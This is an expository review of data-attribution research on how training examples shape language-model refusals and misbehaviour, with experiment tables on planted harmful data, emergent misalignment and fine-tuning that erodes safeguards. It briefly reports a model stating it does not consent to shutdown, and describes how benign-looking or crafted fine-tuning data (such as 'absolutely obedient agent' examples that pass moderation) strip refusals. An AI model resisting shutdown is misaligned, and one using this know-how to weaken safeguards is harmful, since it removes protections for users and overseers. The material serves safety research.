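EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates each layer's curvature separately with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights and a curvature matrix of 280 trillion entries, but the two small matrices have only 34 million entries in total. EK-FAC then corrects the curvature estimate along the directions that those matrices define. It ignores any interaction between layers, and it assumes that a layer's inputs and output gradients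 vary independently when it chooses the directions.

TRAK uses random projection to compress each example's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, and estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. The compression loses detail, and TRAK treats the trained model's output as linear in its parameters, which is only roughly true. Its scores are noisy unless the researcher averages them over several trained models, which brings back some of the computation that retraining requires.

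LESS, designed to select fine-tuning data, does not use curvature. It too compresses the gradients, adjusts them for how the optimizer scales each step, and scores each training example by the cosine between its gradient and that of the target behaviour. Because a cosine ignores the length of the gradients, the score can rank examples but does not estimate how much the refusal rate would change.

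Representation similarity takes even less compute. It compares the model's activations on a training example with its activations on the behaviour of interest. It doesn't estimate the effect of training, but it performs well against the other methods in several of the tests below.

### The first large-scale use

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to large language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The previous record was 300 million. In the paper's tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster.

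In one example, an AI assistant said that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages only shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Larger models seemed to generalize from the meaning of a text as well as its words. But this generalization had limits, since influence fell almost to zero when the researchers reversed the order of key phrases.

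Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was spread over many passages. Their study covered only pretraining data, even when the answer came from a fine-tuned assistant. They cautioned that, in neural networks, influence functions poorly match the results of actual retraining. They better approximate the response of a model that stays close to its trained parameters.

### Searching for planted harmful examples

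In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) used LESS-style scores to find harmful examples in a mostly harmless dataset. A harmful answer consists largely of ordinary words, so a gradient summed over the whole answer mostly reflects ordinary writing. Their method, DABUF, reduces this noise by comparing the data with confirmed unsafe examples. A safety classifier flags fewer than 200 training examples, and people discard the false alarms. DABUF then ranks all the data by how closely each example's gradient matches those of the examples that remain.

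In one experiment, the researchers added 97 harmful answers and 127 refusals from ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, to 41,573 ordinary conversations. In another, they added responses to XSTest questions, 65 of them harmful and 121 of them refusals. They measured each ranking by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.002 for a random one here. On ToxicChat, DABUF scored 0.52 with Llama 3 8B, and the best classifier, WildGuard, scored 0.45. On the XSTest data, WildGuard scored 0.86 and DABUF scored 0.74. DABUF's scores may be too high, because the dataset it searched included the examples people had already confirmed.

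After training on all the data, including the XSTest answers, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 50% of the test prompts. Retraining without the 100 examples that another classifier, Llama Guard, ranked highest left that figure at 50%, but retraining without DABUF's top 100 cut it to 5%. Both lists contained the same number of harmful examples. DABUF may have found the more damaging ones, or Llama Guard's list may have included more useful refusals. The test had only 20 prompts, though, so the difference is nine answers. With the ToxicChat data and 30 test prompts, DABUF's lead over WildGuard was one answer for Llama 3 8B and four for Gemma 2 9B.

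### Attributing to a concept

Tracing a single answer to training examples can also turn up examples related to the wrong part of the answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that advised a user to take violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. When the researchers grouped by topic the training examples that an ordinary influence function rated most influential, legal terms, tax relief and dining were near the top.

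Their alternative keeps the formula but changes the behaviour. Let $a(x)$ be the model's activations on text $x$, and let $v$ be a direction that represents a concept such as "evil". Concept Influence sets

$$f(\theta) = v^{\top} a(x)$$

so the score estimates how much a training example strengthens the concept, whatever words the answer happens to contain. For the revenge answer, the top groups were now about subjects such as slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

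Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful, then removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained. On all four datasets, removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence lowered a judge's "evil" score more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. In the insecure-code dataset, training on only the highest-ranked examples produced a score about ten times as high as training on the full dataset, which suggests that a minority of examples caused most of the misbehaviour.

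They also derived two shortcuts. Both drop the curvature and most of the gradient calculation. *Projection difference* compares the activations for the training response $y$ with those for the model's own response $y'$ to the same prompt, and *vector filter* uses the training response alone:

$$v^{\top}\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad v^{\top} a(x,y)$$

Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time to calculate the curvature. Projection difference took 142 seconds and vector filter took 57. The two faster methods worked well when the harmful training data resembled the test questions. They were less reliable on math problems with deliberate mistakes, where vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

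On OpenAssistant, a real set of human-written conversations, vector filter did best. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the full set raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. These differences in evil score are small and near the bottom of the scale, and the score doesn't measure jailbreaks or over-refusal.

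### When training on one harm affects another

Refusal training can have side effects that a label such as "violence" would not lead anyone to expect. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) looked for such side effects in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They began with a simple model of when it refuses. From a sparse autoencoder they took 75 features that differed between harmful and harmless prompts. They recorded the features' activity on several thousand prompts in a table $X$, and the log-probability that the response begins "I can't" in a list $Y$. A regression then gave each feature a weight:

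$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^{\top} Y$$

A positive weight means the feature predicts refusal. The researchers next took 200 training pairs, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests with answers. For each pair, they trained the model for one step, measured the changes in its activations and in the probability of "I can't", and calculated how the weights $W$ would shift. This separates an example's effect on how the model represents prompts from its effect on how likely the model is to refuse prompts that it represents as before.

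One pair teaches the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, it pushed the feature for violent scenes towards refusal. It did the same to features for descriptions of religious and ethnic groups and for demeaning requests about protected groups, but it moved a feature for copyright-permission requests towards compliance. Another pair contains a refusal of a mildly sexual comparison question. It most affected a general feature for harmless requests for information, which could plausibly lead to over-refusal.

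But these shifts are in the regression weights, and Habibi and colleagues did not check them by asking the retrained model about religion or copyright. The regression is also a crude summary of the model. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted whether the model would refuse with 69.6% accuracy, barely better than the 68.0% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

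A small retraining experiment gives some support to the method as a guide for human reviewers. One version of the training set left out pairs that a fixed rule had flagged, and another left out pairs that people judged misdirected after seeing which features they affected most. These are the results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
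|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 |
| Without pairs flagged by the rule | 96 | 36 |
| Without pairs flagged by people | 96 | 28 |

Human review prevented ten of the 38 needless refusals, but also one correct refusal. However, each version was trained only once, and no comparison model had the same number of pairs removed at random. A smaller set with a different balance of refusals and answers might have done as well.

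### Can the scores find known culprits?

Several studies tested attribution methods by planting harmful examples in ordinary data, so the correct answers were known. In an early one, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful examples and a varying number of harmless ones. They checked whether the example with the highest influence on a harmful answer was itself harmful. When half the data were harmful, three influence methods were right 92.5% to 95% of the time. When about 8% were harmful, they were right between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time, no better than picking at random. The accuracy of representation similarity stayed above 97%.

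Li and colleagues blamed errors in approximating the curvature and uncertainty about whether training had converged. They also blamed a more basic problem, which is that a large change in a model's parameters does not necessarily change its behaviour much. They did not test EK-FAC. They also assumed that harmful examples have the most influence on harmful answers, which is reasonable, but they did not check this for individual examples by retraining.

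Real alignment data contain many refusals of harmful requests, and these make the search much harder. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, then repeated the test with refusals of toxic prompts mixed in. These are the average AUPRC scores for Llama-3.2-1B, along with two safety classifiers:

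| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Representation similarity | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The attribution methods often misidentified refusals as unsafe examples, presumably because both begin with the same kind of prompt. A developer who deleted the top-ranked examples would also delete some of the safety training data. The classifiers lost little accuracy, so anyone who only wants to find openly harmful answers may not need attribution. Attribution should be more useful for finding examples that look harmless but cause harm, which this test did not include.

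Finding the harmful examples is also not the same as undoing their effect. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a test with 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on all of them gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Each method then removed half the data:

| Method | Harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
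|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC removed slightly more of the harmful examples than the activation method did, but the model retrained on its filtered data gave misaligned answers twice as often. A detection score alone can therefore be misleading about how much safer the retrained model will be.

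Refusal was an exception to the same researchers' mostly negative results on ordinary fine-tuning data. It was the only one of the seven habits they studied in OLMo 3 that filtering clearly reduced. Refusals did not increase when they trained the model on coding problems alone, but did when they added the quarter of the documents that a probe or judge ranked highest for refusal. They suggest that fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse, but mostly just brings out other habits, such as presenting both sides of an issue, that the model had already picked up. If so, refusals are easier to trace to fine-tuning data than most behaviours. However, the experiment used only about 1% of OLMo 3's SFT data, and the probe and the judge were again the best methods.

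### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

An influence score estimates the effect of giving a training example more or less weight, so it should work best when used to delete or upweight the top examples. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues ranked SFT examples with EK-FAC and selected 2.5% of them. They then compared deleting these examples or doubling their weight with keeping the prompts and rewriting the responses. To check whether the selection mattered, they made the same changes to randomly chosen examples.

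The main tests used questions with no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world. Across four models, deleting or upweighting influential training examples had weak effects that sometimes went the wrong way. The models consistently declined more often when the responses in those examples were rewritten to decline, and less often when they were rewritten to give an answer.

The researchers repeated the experiment for safety refusals in OLMo 2 7B. The table gives safety scores for the examples with the highest influence on refusal and for random ones. Without any changes, the model scored 0.79 on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and 0.84 on HarmBench.

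| Change to the selected examples | WildJailbreak, influential | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, influential | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Double the weight | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

Deleting the examples that, according to their scores, taught the model to refuse left it about as safe as before, and safer than deleting random examples did. Doubling their weight made it slightly less safe. The formula behind the scores was derived to predict the effects of such changes, but it failed here, perhaps because the other 97.5% of the data taught the same refusals. Rewriting the responses teaches the model something new, so its effect doesn't depend on whether other examples teach the same thing as the old responses.

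The scores were still somewhat useful for choosing which responses to rewrite, but not in every case. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples as compliance did almost as much damage as rewriting the influential ones.

Rewriting the examples as refusals also lowered the model's XSTest score from 0.52 to 0.25. Luo and colleagues interpret this drop as over-refusal, which is plausible, but rewriting the same examples as compliance lowered the score to 0.25 too, so something other than refusal probably affects the score.

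### How far the methods agree

Two attribution methods that measure the same thing should give similar rankings. In November 2026, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth) compared twelve methods. Some used gradients, and others used the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and had every method score 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset.

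Methods that used different kinds of information produced very different rankings. The correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tried an easier test, in which they used one method's scores for two documents to predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. Among pairs of different kinds, only word overlap and embeddings passed 65%.

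Even closely related methods could give different results on alignment data. On an SFT mixture based on Tülu 3, gradients adjusted for the optimizer, as in LESS, predicted the choices of a full influence function with only 56% accuracy. On the other four datasets, accuracy was 11 to 20 points higher. A developer looking for the Tülu 3 examples that cause a failure could therefore get quite different lists from two reasonable methods.

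The researchers looked at some of the documents that each method rated as similar. Several methods grouped safety refusals with examples in which the model states the cutoff date of its knowledge. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the model doesn't give a normal answer to a task. This grouping could help someone studying how refusals spread, but it could mislead someone looking for the cause of one particular refusal. The study shows that the methods can't all be accurate, but the researchers did no retraining to find out which ones are.

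### What attribution would need to become a forecast

In its usual form, attribution explains a failure someone has already seen. The formula uses gradients from the trained model, and $f$ has to be a particular behaviour, usually an answer the model has already given. TURF, which traces Tülu 3's failures through descriptions of its data, has the same limitation, and so does the probe for OLMo 2's responses to harmful requests with formatting instructions.

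A forecast would have to use the model as it is before training. Let $\theta_0$ be its parameters and $\eta$ the size of a training step. If the model took one small step on each example in a proposed dataset, the behaviour would change by about

$$\Delta f \approx -\,\eta \sum_{z} \nabla f(\theta_0)^{\top}\, \nabla L(z,\theta_0)$$

This method adds up the effects of all the examples, whereas most attribution studies only rank examples by their effect. A developer choosing between two datasets needs the total, because a dataset with a few very harmful examples might also contain enough refusals to offset them. The approximation gets worse as training goes on, since the gradients change with every step. Recalculating the gradients after a short trial run is an easy remedy, but the forecast then comes during training rather than before it.

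Some of the methods already work from the model as it was before fine-tuning. Habibi and colleagues take single training steps from that model, and the shortcuts from Kowal and colleagues need only the model and a concept direction. Kowal and colleagues point out that developers could use them to anticipate the effects of data. So far, both groups have used the scores to choose examples for removal, not to predict how often the trained model would refuse or comply.

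A developer would also have to name the behaviours in advance. They could write a standard list of harmful requests, jailbreak forms and borderline harmless questions, pair each with a refusal and a compliant answer, and calculate $\Delta f$ for each one. Directions for general concepts such as refusal would cover more cases with less work.

The total is not a probability of failure. To turn it into one, the developer would need the scores and outcomes of many earlier training runs, and would have to commit to a prediction before the next run starts. The developer could then compare that prediction with one from a judge that only reads the data, to see whether using gradients improves the prediction. The filtering experiments give some reason to doubt that it does.

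## Fine-tuning sets that weaken existing safeguards

A company that fine-tunes an open chat model for its own work is well placed to predict whether the training will weaken the model's safeguards. It has both the aligned model and the new data before it starts, so it can calculate activations and gradients in advance. Prediction is difficult because the new data usually contain nothing harmful. Even a set of math problems can weaken refusals, and a search for toxic content won't reveal that risk.

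### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In an early demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on ordinary datasets: Alpaca and Dolly, which are collections of instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share rated 5, the most harmful.

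| Model | New data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

These were plain requests that the models used to refuse almost every time. The loss of refusals was consistently greater for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. Qi and colleagues suggested that the original safety data, or the pretraining data, might cover the categories unevenly.

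Adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca fine-tuning set lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety failure rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further. Larger step sizes and smaller batches generally weakened safeguards more. *DataRx* (2026) suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk because they used small step sizes and models with strong safeguards.

Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples in which the model calls itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out harmless requests. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged any of the ten, but after training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to 87.3% of the test requests. Although these examples were a deliberate attack, they show that content filters can miss training data that weakens a model's safeguards.

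### Surface features

The easiest alternative to a content filter is to measure simple properties of the text. *Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 such properties with how often jailbreaks worked after fine-tuning, and six of the correlations were statistically significant. Jailbreaks worked more often when the dataset had longer responses (a rank correlation of 0.71) or more toxic prompts (0.71), and less often when the wording of the responses was more varied (−0.71).

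The p-values make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The correlations come from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and six datasets. The p-values match a sample of 18 (six datasets times three attacks), but each dataset's toxicity is the same for all three attacks, so the 18 points are not independent. With six independent points, a rank correlation of 0.71 would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

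Two of the six datasets consist of openly harmful answers. These raised average attack success from 18.8% to 42.5% and 61.7%, while the four harmless ones raised it only to between 20.0% and 21.7%. The largest increase for a harmless dataset under any attack was five percentage points, or four of the 80 test prompts. The harmful datasets have more toxic text and longer responses, so the correlations may mostly reflect that training on harmful answers weakens safeguards. The harmless legal dataset was less toxic than Alpaca and had shorter responses, yet jailbreaks worked slightly more often after training on it.

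Pandey and colleagues also estimated whether these properties act by changing the model's activations, but that analysis depends on the same six datasets. A company couldn't use these results to choose between two harmless datasets.

### Closeness to harmful examples

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked at how individual examples would affect the model. They first used keywords to remove harmful content and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly. They then took ten harmful requests about illegal activities and paired each with a harmful answer and, separately, with a refusal. They used these pairs as reference points for two rankings.

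The first ranking compares the model's activations at the end of each harmless response with those at the end of the harmful answers, and picks the harmless examples with the highest cosine similarity.

The second uses gradients, in a simplified version of LESS. Let $g(z)$ be the gradient for example $z$, scaled to a standard length, and let $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ be the average gradients for the harmful answers and the refusals. The score is

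$$\text{score}(z) = g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

A high score means that training on $z$ should favour harmful answers over refusals. The gradients are computed over only the first ten tokens of a response, because those often determine whether the model refuses.

He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100 examples at a time and tested it on 520 plain harmful requests. Each figure is an average over five training runs:

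| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples chosen by activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 examples chosen by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| The whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Without fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to none of the requests. After fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples, it did so for 65.8% of them, about the same rate as after fine-tuning on the harmless Alpaca examples that most weakened its safeguards.

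The gradient method needed the comparison with refusals. When the researchers ranked Alpaca examples only by closeness to harmful answers, fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-ranked led to harmful answers 53.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for the 100 highest-ranked. When the ranking also used refusals, the figures were 3.8% for the lowest-ranked and 66.5% for the highest-ranked. This may be because harmful answers and refusals follow the same requests, so subtracting one product from the other removes what they have in common.

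The examples that He and colleagues selected using Llama 2 7B also weakened the safeguards of other models, though less severely. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on the activation-based selection raised its rate of harmful answers to 57.0%, compared with 25.9% for random examples. For Gemma 7B, the rates were 49.3% and 34.2%. A company that fine-tunes a closed model could therefore use an open one to look for risky examples.

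### Lists and mathematics

The top Alpaca examples chosen by activations were all lists or bullet points. Of the 100 chosen by gradients, 45 asked for a list. When He and colleagues used hate speech instead of illegal activities as the harmful reference, 32 of the 100 were math or unit-conversion questions.

They tested both formats directly by training on 100 random examples of each. The list examples led to harmful answers 39.4% of the time, and the math examples 56.3%. They also rewrote only the responses in 100 random examples as lists, in some cases just by adding "1." at the start, which raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is the best evidence that format matters, because the topics stayed the same. The rewriting may work by teaching the model to begin with something other than "I'm sorry". In their experiments on over-refusal, Kim and Kim also found that the opening of a response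 had a large effect.

An auditor could count lists and math problems without access to the model, but a company that wants a math tutor can't simply remove the math. He et al. used a gradient method to rank GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by risk to safety. Training on 100 random problems led to harmful answers 41.0% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the 100 rated riskiest and 19.4% for the 100 rated safest. Accuracy on new problems was 21.0% after training on the riskiest set and 19.2% after training on the safest. The company could therefore reduce the damage and lose only a little accuracy, but the original model already scored 18.4%, so the safest set improved it by only 0.8 percentage points.

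The activation ranking was backwards for GSM8K. Fine-tuning on the problems it ranked riskiest led to harmful answers 18.3% of the time, compared with 47.3% for those it ranked safest. A company that used the ranking to filter its data would have kept the problems that weakened safeguards more.

### Similarity to the original safety data

The damage could also depend on how similar the new data are to the examples that taught the model to refuse. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that more similar data are more dangerous, because training on them changes the same weights that produce refusals.

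Meta's safety data are not public, so they trained their own chat models from the Llama 2 base models. They used 52,000 ordinary conversations and up to 7,774 harmful prompts with safe responses from Llama 2's chat model. For each new task, they chose the safety examples whose activations were most or least similar to the task's data. They trained a model with each selection, then fine-tuned it on the task. The table gives the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer. (SAMSum is a set of messenger conversations with summaries.)

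| Model and new data | All safety examples | 5,000 most similar | 5,000 random | 5,000 least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 32.3% | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, SAMSum | 29.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 13B, Alpaca | 38.0% | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| 13B, SAMSum | 53.3% | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

The safety data least similar to the task gave the lowest rates of unsafe answers among the three selections in all four rows, by as much as 10.3 percentage points compared with the most similar. But using all the safety examples worked better than any selection, so the amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity to the task. Random selection didn't always give a rate between the other two. With only 1,000 safety examples, the 7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca gave unsafe answers 56.3% of the time after random selection and 48.3% after selection for high similarity.

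Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a provider could calculate this similarity for several models and offer the customer the one whose safety data least resemble the customer's data. They didn't test this on real commercial models, and only someone with access to the safety data could do it. Adding safety examples to the new data is simpler. When such examples made up about 3% of the SAMSum mixture, the rate for the 7B model with all its safety data fell from 29.7% to 2.7%.

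Another of their experiments suggests checking how uniform the new data are. They grouped Alpaca examples by activations and fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model on 100 random examples from a group of list questions. The resulting model gave harmful answers 56.3% of the time, compared with 40.7% after fine-tuning on 100 examples chosen for their closeness to harmful ones. Their explanation is that very similar examples make the model fit a narrow pattern and lose other behaviour. But because the group consisted of lists, this test can't separate the effect of uniformity from that of the list format.

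### A risk score for every example

Picking out the worst 100 examples doesn't tell a company what to do with the other thousands. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, developed a score for the whole dataset, called SQSD (Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation). It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on harmful answers, and train another on safety preference pairs with DPO. The resulting changes in the parameters define a danger direction $V_{\text{danger}}$ and a safety direction $V_{\text{safety}}$.
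2. For each new example $z$, calculate the change $\Delta W_m(z)$ that one training step would make to each part $m$ of the model.
3. Measure how much more closely that change points towards danger than towards safety, and add up the results:

$$\text{SQSD}(z)=\sum_m \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z)\rVert}\cdot\big(\hat V_{\text{danger},m}-\hat V_{\text{safety},m}\big)$$

The hats mean that each direction has length 1. Short responses tend to have larger gradients, and dividing by the length of $\Delta W_m(z)$ prevents them from getting high scores for that reason alone.

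To test the score, the researchers sorted the examples in Alpaca and Dolly into five bands by risk and fine-tuned a separate model on 1,000 examples from each band. For Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on Dolly, the attack success rates were 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%, from the riskiest band to the safest.

They compared SQSD with He and colleagues' two rankings and three other methods. LARF compares activations in the layers most sensitive to safety. Self-Inf-N looks for examples with unusual gradients. A reward model simply reads each example and rates how safe it is. These are averages over three models and two datasets:

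| Method | Uses | Gap between riskiest and safest bands | Attack success fell from band to band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD, danger direction from BeaverTails | Gradients | 55 points | 5 of 6 cases |
| SQSD, danger direction from Aegis | Gradients | 44 points | 5 of 6 |
| Reward model | Text | 44 points | 1 of 6 |
| LARF | Activations | 34 points | 0 of 6 |
| He and colleagues | Gradients | 7 points | 1 of 6 |
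| Self-Inf-N | Gradients | 6 points | 0 of 6 |
| He and colleagues | Activations | 1 point | 0 of 6 |

Gradient-based methods produced both the best rankings and some of the worst. The reward model matched the weaker version of SQSD on the gap without using gradients, so some of the risk seems to be detectable from the text alone. However, the reward model was much less reliable in the middle bands. He and colleagues designed their methods to find extreme examples, which may be why the methods did poorly at ranking whole datasets.

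SQSD scores also carried over to other models. Scores from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked data correctly for the 32-billion-parameter one, where attack success fell from 29% in the riskiest band to 2% in the safest. SQSD's main drawback is that it needs some training first. Besides the two model copies that define the directions, it uses a checkpoint from partway through a fine-tuning run, when safety is changing quickly. With a less sensitive starting point, attack success in the riskiest band was 38% instead of 71%.

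A sum of these scores would also predict the total damage poorly. As Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, its parameters first moved far in the danger direction while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the safety score dropped below 1. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites other cases where a model stayed safe for several training steps and then failed abruptly. A dataset could therefore seem safe in a short trial run and still cause a collapse later.

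### Filtering a full-size dataset

In *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026), Reddy, Abbas and colleagues applied gradient scores to all of Tülu 3's SFT data. They saved computation by using only the network's last four blocks and leaving out the curvature. The scoring took about an hour on eight H100 chips. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers.

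Training on the data left after filtering reduced the success of GCG attacks by up to 22% across Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. GCG adds an automatically chosen string of characters to a harmful request. General ability mostly stayed the same or improved. The filter worked better than both a language-model judge and He and colleagues' gradient method. A judge had done best in the earlier filtering experiments with planted financial advice, but those harmful examples were much easier to recognize by reading. The examples removed here included failed attempts to use software tools, arithmetic told as a story and direct coding tasks, which a judge has little reason to flag.

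*DataShield* (2026) uses less compute and ranks examples by how far they shift the model's activations in a direction that represents compliance. It also reports outperforming LARF and He and colleagues' approach in most tests. In all three of these comparisons, the researchers' own method performed best, so an independent test of SQSD, DataShield and Reddy and colleagues' filter on the same data would be useful.

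### When the choice of examples hardly matters

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned models on three sets of 100 harmless examples: those whose gradients conflicted most with safety, those whose gradients conflicted least, and a random selection. All three sets damaged the models' safeguards to a comparable degree, which contradicts the assumption behind all the methods above that some harmless examples are much more dangerous than others. Across their experiments, attack success rose from near zero to as much as 85.7% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

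One explanation is that refusals depend on a few directions in the last layers, which even a little training can disturb. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing was still present in the activations, but the signal for complying had become stronger. Starting the response with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut attack success by 50% without retraining. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, reduced the early damage but gave less protection as the amount of data grew.

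This is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on the 100 safest Alpaca examples led to harmful answers only 3.8% of the time. The difference may be partly due to the models. Guo and colleagues did their main analysis on a model they had aligned themselves, and its refusals may have been easier to break than those of Llama 2's chat model. If a model's refusals break easily, a company could predict that every dataset will make it less safe and usually be right, but this wouldn't help the company choose between datasets.

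### Training a model on its own answers

Fine-tuning might damage refusals whatever the data contain, just because it changes the model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested this with a control in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions from Alpaca and Dolly, but replaced the original answers with the model's own. They repeated each run with five training seeds and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests.

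The models trained on their own answers complied with far fewer unsafe requests than those trained on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, safety improved at first, and after five passes through the data it was only slightly worse than before fine-tuning. Most of the damage therefore comes from the original answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

The control doesn't show whether the original answers weaken safety because of their meaning, their format or their unfamiliarity. He and colleagues' results with rewritten lists suggest that format alone can weaken it. Unfamiliarity could also matter, because a model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them should change its parameters less than training on unfamiliar text. A company could easily measure unfamiliarity before training by calculating the average probability the model assigns to the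 new responses, but Fraser and colleagues did not test whether this predicts the loss of safety.

It is also somewhat unclear whether the starting model was instruction-tuned. The paper describes it that way but links to the base version, which would have fewer safeguards to lose. After four passes through the original Dolly data, the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% depending only on the seed, a wider spread than most of the gaps in Hsiung and colleagues' table.

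### Chat templates

A chat template is the fixed text that software puts around a user's message before the model reads it. The template for Llama 2's chat models has markers before and after the message, and can also include a safety prompt, which is a system prompt that tells the model to be helpful but safe. A company can choose different templates for fine-tuning and for use, but usually chooses the same one for both.

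Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that this choice can change the result completely. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on GSM8K with different templates and tested it on 400 plain harmful requests. The "Alpaca" template here adds the standard introduction from the Alpaca dataset to the chat markers. The table gives attack success, averaged over three seeds for the fine-tuned models:

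| Template in fine-tuning | Plain chat template in use | Alpaca template in use | Safety prompt in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Plain chat | 11.0% | 20.5% | 1.1% |
| Alpaca | 8.1% | 46.4% | 1.0% |
| Safety prompt | 6.8% | 18.9% | 18.1% |

Every fine-tuned row uses the same training problems, yet attack success ranges from 1.0% to 46.4%. It is high when the training and test templates match, possibly because the model has learned to answer whatever comes in that format. Even the safety prompt gave much less protection when the model had also seen it during training. Training with the plain template and then testing with the Alpaca one still raised attack success from 4.8% to 20.5%, so a mismatch alone isn't enough to keep the model safe.

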